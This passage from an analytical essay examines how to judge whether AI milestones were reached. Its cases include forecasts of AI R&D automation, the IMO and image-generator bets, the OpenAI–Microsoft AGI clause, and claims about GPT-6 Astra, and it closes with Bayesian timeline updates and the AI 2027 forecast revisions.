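| February 2027 | AI can do virtually all AI R&D | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists | Not yet due |

For the March event, Redwood suggested halving METR's 50% time horizon to estimate how long a task AI could usually complete inside a company. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview that month and found a time horizon of at least 16 hours, half of which is at least eight hours, or one working day. The conversion is only a guess, but progress was clearly faster than Redwood had expected, because its extrapolation of METR's trend reached 16 hours only at the end of 2026.

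The June event would need a time horizon of about 160 hours by the same conversion, which is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure. OpenAI's intervention figures are evidence against it, because Redwood also expected AI to succeed at the vast majority of tasks lasting a day or two. But those figures cover several months and a different company, so they don't rule it out for Anthropic's best internal model.

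September's event is the most likely to cause a jingle error. Redwood wrote that AI would, with a little management, be able to do the job of a junior research engineer, and OpenAI announced its research intern that same month. But Redwood's junior engineer could usually finish work that would take a person many months, whereas OpenAI's definition covers only work that takes up to a few days. Anthropic's poll result of 12 times, if reliable, would easily exceed Redwood's fivefold speed-up.

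The share of code that AI writes is no substitute for these tests. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by about September 2025, and Redwood Research judged that this had not happened. By May 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged. This is a large change in how its engineers work, but it doesn't show how much faster they produce useful results. In 2025, when Claude was already writing a large share of the code, staff estimated that it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

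Redwood also suggested projects that outsiders could check, such as rewriting the compiler for the Rust programming language from scratch in C with similar performance. A public attempt at a project of this size would be better evidence than another staff poll.

The main forecast is still unresolved. To stay on Redwood's schedule, Anthropic's AI would have to go from mostly assisting its researchers to being able to do virtually all research engineering by December, which looks very unlikely. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That could still be after Redwood's July 2027 deadline, in which case Anthropic's forecast would have been wrong by only a few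 months.

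## Settling a dispute over whether a milestone was reached

Two people can disagree about whether a system reached a milestone even after seeing the same evidence. Before anyone rules, it helps to ask each side what discovery would change their mind. If one of them answers "a recording of the system doing the task unaided", the two disagree about the facts, and better evidence may be enough to settle it. If no discovery would move either of them, they are probably reading the terms differently, and someone has to decide what the terms mean.

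### Who should decide

A good judge has no stake in the answer, can see the evidence, and rules while the verdict is still useful. Most people who could judge a milestone lack at least one of these qualities.

| Possible judge | Independence | Access to evidence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster | Weak, with a reputation at stake | Knows what the forecast meant, but usually sees only public evidence | Immediate |
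| The opponent | Weak, except when conceding | Public evidence | Immediate if the opponent concedes |
| The question's author | Fair, unless the author has also placed a bet | Knows the purpose of the terms | Days, if the author is still active |
| An expert panel | Good if both sides accept its members | Depends on what the developer hands over | Weeks or months |
| Official examiners | Good | Full answers and the official marking scheme | Depends on the event's timetable |
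| The developer | Weakest | Best, including failed runs | Immediate |
| An AI model | Uncertain, especially if its maker also built the system | Large amounts of published material | Minutes |

Some arrangements combine two kinds of judge, as Metaculus does when a question's author votes with two experts. A judge with a stake can also give strong evidence by ruling against their own side. An opponent of the forecast who admits to being wrong has probably looked for a reason not to and found none, whereas a forecaster who claims to have been right adds little to what everyone could already see.

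### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school pupils, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how soon an AI system could win a gold medal there. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts. Christiano put the probability that an AI system built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also put the probability that such a system could solve the hardest problem, normally problem 6, below 4%.

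Paul Christiano settled one possible dispute in advance by writing that a silver or bronze medal for an AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad would earn Eliezer Yudkowsky no credit in their bet. When Google DeepMind announced in July 2024 that its AI had reached the silver-medal standard, nobody had to argue about whether that was close enough to gold.

They were less careful about a condition they had borrowed. The IMO Grand Challenge, a public competition to build such a system, required developers to release it as open source before the first day of the Olympiad. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle", because a judge might have to say no even though the technical capability existed. His 16% forecast covered only the capability. Christiano's summary of the bet referred to the "time controls etc. of grand challenge", so it was unclear whether "etc." included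 the open-source requirement.

*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet that avoided both this problem and the lack of a judge. The bettors agreed that a closed system would count, and they named the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz to settle any disagreement.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had no third person to judge their bet. A Manifold market on it, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, was to resolve to yes if either of them acknowledged that an AI system had succeeded. One trader objected that this rule favoured yes because only one of them had to agree. The trader was right, because Yudkowsky could have resolved the market by declaring himself the winner. Requiring both to agree would have favoured no, because the loser could have refused indefinitely. A safer rule would accept a concession by the loser and otherwise send the question to someone with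 no stake in the bet.

Traders also argued about the date. In early 2025 one suggested testing OpenAI's o3-mini on the 2024 problems, and thought a gold score should count if the model had never seen them. Another replied that the model had to exist before the contest. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 Olympiad could now count. This favoured his own side by making a yes harder to reach, but his 2022 post already included the words "built before the IMO". The requirement was also sensible, because a later model might have trained on the answers.

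In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the company's experimental model worked under the same rules as the contestants. According to Wei, it had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

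OpenAI had three former Olympiad medallists mark its proofs, while the Olympiad's official coordinators marked Google DeepMind's. Each system solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold that year. One lost point would have meant silver, so the choice of examiners mattered. OpenAI's examiners knew the contest well, but the company had picked them. But the bet needed only one system to succeed, and the official coordinators had passed Google DeepMind's.

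Later in 2025 the market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. His concession is convincing because he had far more to lose from a yes than to gain from a no. He had proposed measuring the credit in bits, using the ratio of the two forecasts:

Yes: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

No: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

Neither company had released its system as open source, so the answer under the Grand Challenge's full rules would still be no. Yes is the right verdict for the bet as the two men understood it, and a record of the verdict should mention that understanding.

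Christiano's other forecast held, because no AI system solved problem 6 in 2025. According to Planned Obsolescence, several systems got a perfect 42 at the Olympiad of July 2026, a year too late to count against him. A claim to a gold medal depends much less on the examiner at 42 points than at 35, since a stricter examiner could deduct several points from a 42 and the score would still earn gold. But a claim that a system fully solved the hardest problem still depends on how someone marked that one proof.

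### Scott Alexander's bet on image generators

In 2022, image generators were poor at compositionality, which here means combining the parts of a scene as the description requires. If someone asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix this soon. A commenter named Vitor thought the problem was much more fundamental, and in June 2022 the two bet $100 on the question.

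Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* sets out the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image model available, which Alexander could choose:

- a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, as stained glass;
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting;
- a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail, as digital art;
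- an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick, as a 3D render;
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, as pixel art.

The model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten had the scene "correct in every particular". If he and Vitor disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

Alexander claimed victory in September 2022 based on images from Google's Imagen. Imagen would not generate people, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. The robot farmer was doubtful, but it wore a little hat, and he thought using a robot had made that prompt harder. He was stricter about another Google model, Parti, which got two prompts right and a third only on its eleventh image.

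Readers objected that Imagen's pictures weren't right. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI employs data labelers, had his team grade them, and the team accepted only the cat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail. The robot didn't look much like a farmer or seem to be in a cathedral, and its ball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait for 2025.

Everyone could see the pictures, but Chen's team was useful because it had no stake in the bet and took "every particular" literally. It is less clear whether the robots were a fair substitution. In his 2022 post, Alexander calls them "not-in-the-original-bet", but in his later account he says he and Vitor had agreed to them. Both could be true if they reached that agreement after making the bet, but a dated note of the change would have removed the doubt.

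In January 2024 Chen's team graded newer models, and the best, DALL-E 3, got two prompts right. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) depended on whether Chen was satisfied, and it resolved to no with the community's forecast at 90%. The forecasters had to predict Chen's standards as well as the technology. They had examples of those standards, because Surge had rejected an orange ball and a doubtful bell in 2022.

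The final test was much easier to judge. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) reports that on 1 June ChatGPT 4o got all five scenes right at the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won". The only doubt was again the colour of the ball, which Gwern accepted as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Without that scene, Alexander would still have had four correct, one more than he needed.

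The date of the first success is harder to establish than the verdict. Alexander gave Google's Imagen 3 three out of five in December 2024, but he couldn't reach Chen to confirm the score. By his count, a model met the standard about six months before an independent judge ruled that one had.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, accepted in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won his specific $100 bet, but not that AI had mastered compositionality. An example in Alexander's own post shows that Marcus is right about the wider claim. Alexander asked ChatGPT 4o for an image of a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key, and it couldn't get everything right.

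### The power to declare AGI

The first two verdicts affected reputations and small sums of money, but OpenAI and Microsoft signed contracts under which a verdict that AGI had been reached would have ended valuable rights.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and Microsoft's licences covered only pre-AGI technology. According to VentureBeat, the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI could therefore decide when Microsoft's rights ended. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration based on a single high-performing model.

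The contract apparently had its own definition of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a December 2024 report by The Information that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. That figure is easier to check than the Charter's definition is to apply. But it measures commercial success, and a company might reach it with a popular product that does one thing well. The word "ability" also leaves open whether OpenAI would have to earn the money first.

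In October 2025 the companies changed who would judge whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by the company, but didn't say who would be on the panel or what criteria it would use. The panel could reject a false declaration, but it apparently couldn't act until OpenAI declared AGI, so it offered no protection if OpenAI built AGI and didn't disclose it.

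The new agreement also made less depend on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. But its share of OpenAI's revenue would last only until the panel verified AGI, and its access to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

A further agreement in April 2026 seems to have removed the question. OpenAI (2026) said that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. He is probably right, but this is an inference, because the announcement doesn't mention AGI. Only two months earlier, the companies had said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for judging it were unchanged.

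The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause with contracts that use observable triggers. A catastrophe bond can depend on wind speed at a particular place, which is easier to agree on than the insurance industry's total losses. Biotech companies can make a payment depend on whether the American drug regulator approves a treatment by a certain date. A fixed end date, as in the April agreement, is simpler still. Forecasters can't rely on a date alone, since it doesn't measure capabilities, but they can choose an event that both sides would recognise.

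### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day see Astra as the model that marked the creation of AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there". But Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that he left users to decide whether Astra was AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the launch materials make no formal claim of AGI, so it would be wrong to record that OpenAI declared Astra to be AGI.

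Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, declared without Brockman's hesitation that AGI had arrived, Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang also said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia units and that 400,000 more processors were on the way. Nvidia benefits when people believe that its chips produce AGI, which doesn't make Huang wrong but is a reason to look for evidence beyond his word.

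Huang had said much the same in March, but in response to a specific definition of AGI. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO*, describes an interview in which the podcaster Lex Fridman defined AGI as a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang answered "I think it's now", and noted that Fridman hadn't required the company to last. He put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. A judge could test the March claim against Fridman's definition, but Huang supported it with the possibility of a hit app and cited no billion-dollar company that an AI system had run.

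AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that in September neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold. This was Marcus's main complaint about Huang. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that Marcus said declaring AGI without first defining it muddies the debate, and that Astra falls short of the usual definitions.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called Astra impressive and was pleased that it builds symbolic models of unfamiliar environments, an approach he had long recommended, but he questioned how robust this ability is. He expected Astra to do best where answers are easy to check and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

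Marcus also proposed a test. At the end of 2024, he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on ten varied tasks, and they regard success at eight or more as strong evidence of general ability. Marcus estimated that Astra might manage one or two. The list is older than Astra, so he can't have drawn it up to exclude the model. But he has a stake in the bet, and his figure is only an estimate, so someone else should run the tasks.

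ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, had more direct evidence and no model to sell. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that a human can, just as efficiently. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, which is good evidence of efficient learning in those environments. But Astra reached near-perfect scores on only one of two harnesses, and ARC Prize says that such scores don't prove AGI. The environments are closed and follow fixed rules, while much of the real world is open-ended.

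ARC Prize's position is consistent with what it wrote before Astra about the gap between humans and AI on its tests: "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." This makes closing the gap necessary for AGI but leaves open whether anything else is needed. Some people might still suspect ARC Prize of moving the goalposts, since a benchmark with "AGI" in its name was always likely to suggest that closing the gap would be enough.

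To judge the claim, we first have to choose a definition. The Charter's definition requires outperforming people at most valuable work, and the published results don't show that Astra does. OpenAI reports that it scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of multi-step workflows. These scores don't compare Astra directly with human workers, but they don't support a claim that it outperforms them either. They also fit poorly with Brockman's own description of AGI from earlier in 2026. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he expected AGI to handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, and that he put progress at 70% to 80%.

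Within days, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. A supporter might point to this, but AGI Society answers that a different, more capable internal model produced the proof, while Astra helped to formalise and verify it. Even if the proof is correct, it is mainly evidence about the other model.

### AI models as graders

Checking forecasts against months of news is tedious, but AI models can do much of the searching. In August 2026 "Hurtling through 2026", a forum post on Planned Obsolescence, graded ten predictions its author had made in January. Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol helped with the grading. The predictions covered an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. The author had given AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one.

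The two models disagreed about whether an AI agent could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Fable answered that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and Sol answered that it probably hadn't happened. The author leaned towards Sol but recorded the result as unclear, because an agent might manage it if someone spent more than the party was worth. Both models had the same evidence but interpreted the lack of a documented case differently, much as human judges do when a milestone is worded without a verb.

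Fable also made a mistake that the author caught. The task was to make a four-minute video with at least two characters and a fairly coherent plot from a one-paragraph prompt. Several start-ups seemed to offer such a product, and Fable at first counted the task as done, treating a company's description of its product as a demonstration. When the author asked for the best specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

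Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may rely on the same web pages. Both rated it likely that AI could already make a simple visual novel with two hours of play, and cited games that their sellers advertised as almost entirely AI-made. The author suspected that people had done more for those games than write a single paragraph, but still thought a good harness could probably meet the terms.

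The model assessing the evidence may also not be independent. One of the easier tasks was to play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old, and part of the evidence was that Fable had finished a Pokémon game in June. That result was public, so Fable's opinion mattered little here. In a disputed case, a judge would do better to use a model from another company, remove the developer's name from the evidence, and ask for the best example on each side.

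The forecaster made the final decision on the hardest case, the prediction about a paper in a top mathematics journal. AI agents had since settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write the paper. The forecaster judged the prediction "beaten in spirit" because the mathematics was mainly what they had had in mind. That is honest about their intention, but the terms required a paper, so a reviewer should record the success in mathematics separately and leave the original milestone open.

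### A form for the verdict

"Beaten in spirit" is hard to use later, because it combines what happened with what the forecaster now thinks the terms should have been. Four verdicts cover most cases:

- **Met:** the system satisfies the terms on any reasonable reading.
- **Met on a stated reading:** the system satisfies one reasonable reading but not another, and the record gives the reading.
- **Not met:** the terms are clear enough to apply, and nobody has shown a system that satisfies them by the deadline.
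- **Not judgeable:** the terms are too vague, or the necessary evidence is unavailable.

The record should also include the date the capability was first demonstrated and the date it was recognized. Forecasters need the first date to measure how fast the technology moved, because the date of recognition depends on when a judge looked. The record should also include the dissent, in words the dissenter would accept, and the evidence that would reverse the verdict.

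| Milestone | Verdict | First demonstration | Recognition | Dissent | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI able to win Olympiad gold by 2025 | Met on a stated reading: closed systems count | July 2025 | Later in 2025, by Christiano | The Grand Challenge required open source | An official re-marking below 35 points |
| AI solves the Olympiad's hardest problem by 2025 | Not met | July 2026, after the deadline | August 2026 or earlier | None known | Proof that a system built before the 2025 contest could solve problem 6 |
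| Alexander's five image prompts | Met | December 2024 on Alexander's count; June 2025 on Gwern's | June 2025, by Gwern | Marcus: compositionality remains unsolved | Mistakes in at least three of the five pictures |
| "Astra is AGI", with no definition | Not judgeable | None | None | Brockman and Huang say AGI is here | A definition with a test, agreed before anyone runs it |
| Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's Charter | Not met on published evidence | None | None | Brockman's personal view | Direct comparisons in which Astra beats people at most kinds of paid work |

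A reviewer calculating a Brier score should leave out a milestone that is not judgeable, because entering it as 0 would reward everyone who gave it a low probability. For a milestone met on a stated reading, the reviewer can calculate the score under each reading. If Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet under the Grand Challenge's full rules, Christiano would have won with the same two systems and the same 35 points.

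## Revising a timeline forecast after the verdict

A forecaster can use a judge's verdict on one milestone to revise the predicted dates of milestones still to come. The size of the revision depends on how sure the judge is, and on how much more likely the verdict was if AI is advancing quickly than if it is advancing slowly.

### How far one verdict should move a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability to short timelines, meaning that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives by 2035, and 70% to long ones. She thinks a particular milestone would have been met by now with probability 80% if timelines are short and 40% if they are long. Before anyone judges a candidate, her overall probability that the milestone has been met is:

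0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.24 + 0.28 = 0.52

If the judge is certain that the milestone has been met, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence) raises her probability of short timelines from 30% to 46%:

0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46

If the judge is certain that it hasn't been met, her probability falls to 12.5%:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.06 / 0.48 = 0.125

A judge who is only 60% sure that the candidate qualifies leaves her between these two results, so she averages them using the judge's probabilities:

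0.6 × 0.46 + 0.4 × 0.125 ≈ 0.33

| How sure the judge is that the milestone was met | Probability of short timelines |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 26% |
| 52% | 30% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 80% | 39% |
| 100% | 46% |

If the judge is 60% sure that the milestone has been met, the forecaster should revise her timeline only a little, because she already thought this was 52% likely. If the judge is only 50% sure, she should move very slightly towards longer timelines, even though a headline might describe that verdict as "AI may have reached milestone". If she records the 60% verdict as simply "met", she will move her forecast by 16 points when she should have moved it by three.

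The calculation assumes that 60% is the judge's final probability after weighing everything. A judge might instead mean that verdicts like this one are right 60% of the time. That changes the calculation, but the answer here is still 33% because 52% is close to even odds. The two methods would give quite different results for a milestone that hardly anyone expected.

It also assumes that if this candidate fails, no other system has met the milestone. If there is a 20% chance in that case that an overlooked system has met it, the probability that the milestone has been met rises from 60% to 68%, and the forecaster's final estimate should be 35%.

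The 80% and 40% matter most, and they are guesses. She should write them down before the verdict, because afterwards it is easy to decide that success was likely all along. If she had written 95% and 90%, being certain of "met" would have raised her forecast only from 30% to 31%, while being certain of "not met" would have lowered it to 18%.

Another success that is also twice as likely under short timelines would raise her probability of short timelines from 46% to 63%, but only if the two successes are independent given the timeline. Benchmark records in reasoning and knowledge often reflect the same improvement, in which case she should count them as one success.

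### Two names for nearly the same event

The name given to a capability can change forecasts of it before there is any verdict. In its surveys, AI Impacts asks about human-level AI under two names. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others forecast "full automation of labor". HLMI is about every task, whereas full automation requires that, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

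Researchers expect full automation to arrive much later than HLMI, even though an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so full automation should arrive at about the same time as HLMI, if not earlier. In 2016, researchers' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, and *2022 AI expert survey results* describes the 2016 estimates for full automation as "strikingly later". The gap has since narrowed but is still very large.

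| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from the fourth survey, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that 2,052 people responded to 19,874 invitations and that the analysis covers 1,580 of them. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal from which it drew its list. The answers also predate all the models of 2025 and 2026, so anyone who quotes 2042 as researchers' current view is using a forecast almost two years old.

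The wording of the questions can't explain the changes between rounds, since AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that almost all the questions were identical to those of 2016. Fourteen months of news between 2022 and 2023 moved the forecast date for HLMI 12 years earlier and the date for full automation 48 years earlier. But the remaining wait fell by about 35% in each case, from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for full automation. In the fourth survey the waits fell by another 25% and 20%, respectively. Both groups of respondents seem to have reacted to the news in much the same way, but from very different starting points.

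According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the fourth survey don't know why the starting points differ so much, though they think the different definitions and questions may contribute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the 2023 gap to framing, but it describes HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is a much easier standard than the survey's. From that description, a reader could reasonably conclude that respondents had been comparing an easy milestone with a hard one.

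In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the two dates cannot be reconciled. He asks whether respondents really expect AI that does everything better than people to sit unused for generations, and suspects that many of them assume life will go on as normal. He considers 2047 late but reasonable, and thinks researchers reasoned more clearly when they answered the question about tasks.

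A defender of the later dates could say that "occupation" makes people think of things that "task" doesn't, such as physical work, legal responsibility and customers who want to deal with a person. Some of these are real obstacles to using AI. But the question is about whether machines could do the job, so a respondent who gives a later date because patients prefer human nurses is answering a question about adoption.

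Adamczewski proposes combining the answers to both questions into one forecast. This is sensible if the questions refer to the same event and neither wording is clearly better, and it stops people from quoting whichever date suits them. But combining the answers also hides the disagreement between them, so a report should still give the separate dates. A forecaster who has adopted both dates needs to reconcile them before updating. Otherwise, if the verdict is that HLMI arrived in 2042, she would still expect to wait until 2098 for something HLMI practically guarantees.

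The choice of respondents also matters, though apparently less than the choice of question. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 2025 forecasts whose participants were mostly followers of an AI newsletter and its social media account. Half of them expected HLMI, defined in the same way, by 2030, about 12 years earlier than the researchers who answered in December 2024. Asking similar researchers about occupations instead of HLMI changed the date by 56 years.

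### Forecasts for tasks that AI had already done

Critics of the 2022 survey say that respondents thought AI was years away from some tasks it had already done. If so, these researchers misjudged what AI could do at the time, which is a reason to put less trust in their forecasts for the middle of the century.

The charge depends on disputed verdicts. For example, whether OpenAI's Codex had already met the survey's Python milestone depends on how one reads "given only", so a respondent who in 2022 put that milestone several years away may have been right. The form of the question could also explain some of the forecasts, since people who had to say how many years a task would take may not have thought of answering zero.

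Even if forecasters did predict a future date for a task AI had already done, it is hard to know how far to correct their longer forecasts. Someone who is two years behind the news might put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2059 when better information would have led them to 2057. But someone who missed recent results because they underestimate the pace of progress could be wrong by decades. We can't tell which mistake a forecaster made from a task AI has already done, because the true waiting time is zero and there is nothing to compare their estimate with.

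The 2016 tasks give some evidence against a general tendency to forecast dates that are too late, since on Levermore's scoring the experts expected about nine of the 32 to be met in the time he allowed, and ten were. But the 12-year drop in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 looks like respondents catching up with what AI could already do, because ChatGPT appeared in between. AI Impacts could test this by first asking respondents whether a system has already done each task, then asking when one will. Analysts could then see whether those who were wrong about the present also gave later dates for HLMI.

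### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

The AI Futures Project can update its forecast by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in its detailed scenario, AI 2027. In February 2026 it estimated that quantitative measures of AI progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's speed. It explained in a reply to readers that it had counted nothing released after the end of 2025.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised the figure in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They found a pace of roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them, and Kokotajlo uses 75%. They calculate that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75%, and Kokotajlo adds that it would arrive in early 2028 at 60%.

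These two dates imply that at full speed the automated coder would have arrived about 20 months after AI 2027 came out in April 2025. Dividing 20 months by the pace gives the new date:

- at 75%: 20 / 0.75 ≈ 27 months, or July 2027;
- at 65%: 20 / 0.65 ≈ 31 months, or November 2027;
- at 60%: 20 / 0.60 ≈ 33 months, or January 2028.

Raising the estimated pace from 65% to 75% brings the date forward by about four months. Some of that rise may come from changes in what was graded, because the August grading left out predictions whose dates had passed, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Progress on the coding benchmark had been surprisingly slow, so removing it would tend to raise the average. Measuring how much AI progress itself had sped up would require grading the same predictions both times.

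Several predictions in AI 2027 could not be graded cleanly. The hardest to grade was uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. AI 2027 was written before METR published its study of how AI affected experienced developers' speed, and its estimate of uplift in early 2025 was too high. The forecasters now think uplift in late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025.

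The grade depends on whether progress is judged by the level of uplift or by its change. Suppose the forecast was for uplift to rise from 1.3 to 1.5 during the year, but it rose from 1.1 to 1.3. Judged by level, progress was zero, because uplift had only reached the forecast's starting point. It had still risen by exactly the predicted amount, so the forecast was right if judged by change. The authors graded the actual item by level, the harsher basis, and say that this was arguably unfair.

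The graders left the computing budget of the scenario's leading Chinese company out of the grade because they had too little data on its real counterpart. They kept the prediction about how prominent AI would become in public opinion, which was their biggest error, though they wonder whether they chose a bad measure. The poll they used shows no change from a year ago, but AI seems more prominent to them. They were right to keep the failed measure, because dropping every measure that disagrees with the grader's impression would make the grade worthless.

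One reader objected that the February grading called bioweapon capabilities "on track" based on labels that OpenAI and Anthropic had applied as a precaution. Another pointed out that Agent-1, a fictional model in the scenario, seemed to need an 80% time horizon of at least a week, far beyond any real model at the time. The grading had still marked several predictions about Agent-1 as mostly correct. A grader can defend both verdicts if Agent-1 just means a model that is very useful for AI research, but should then say that the time horizon was not part of the test.

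### What moved the automated coder's date

The AI Futures Project's earlier method extended METR's time-horizon trend until it reached the level at which an AI company would rather lose its programmers than its AI. Nobody knows what that level is. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of it from a time horizon of three years to one year, which moved his forecast date earlier.

Lowering the required time horizon by a factor of three removes log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings from the forecast. This brings the date forward by about six months if the time horizon doubles every four months, or by about eleven if it doubles every seven. Kokotajlo's full model would give a somewhat different answer because its doublings can speed up. None of this change comes from new evidence about what the models can do, but a reader who saw only the dates could easily mistake it for faster progress.

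A forecaster who has learned more about how programmers use AI may now have a good reason to think that one year is enough. But the record should list a new estimate of the requirement separately from a new estimate of the pace, so that readers know which one to dispute.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't even clear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to the automated coder. They now prefer to extend the trend in uplift. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that AI currently makes coding twice as fast, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20:

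log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. This date depends less on the definition than the earlier method's date did. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the level in the full model's median case, adds less than four months.

Current uplift is a bigger source of uncertainty. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the bottom of the range from a METR study, as something like a lower bound. If we start there and leave the other two numbers unchanged, the date moves back to about April 2030. Anthropic staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey. They probably overestimate it, but a constant bias affects the growth rate less than the level, which is one reason to track such answers over time.

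Kokotajlo finds it striking that he gets about the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue, and the agreement makes him somewhat more confident. It deserves only modest weight, because he chose the parameters for all three. The authors admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters.

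The forecasters also clarified what their dates mean. They hadn't specified in earlier forecasts whether the dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of them had assumed the dates didn't. The dates are now conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. If a government delays the automated coder by two years, that delay alone would not show the forecast was wrong.

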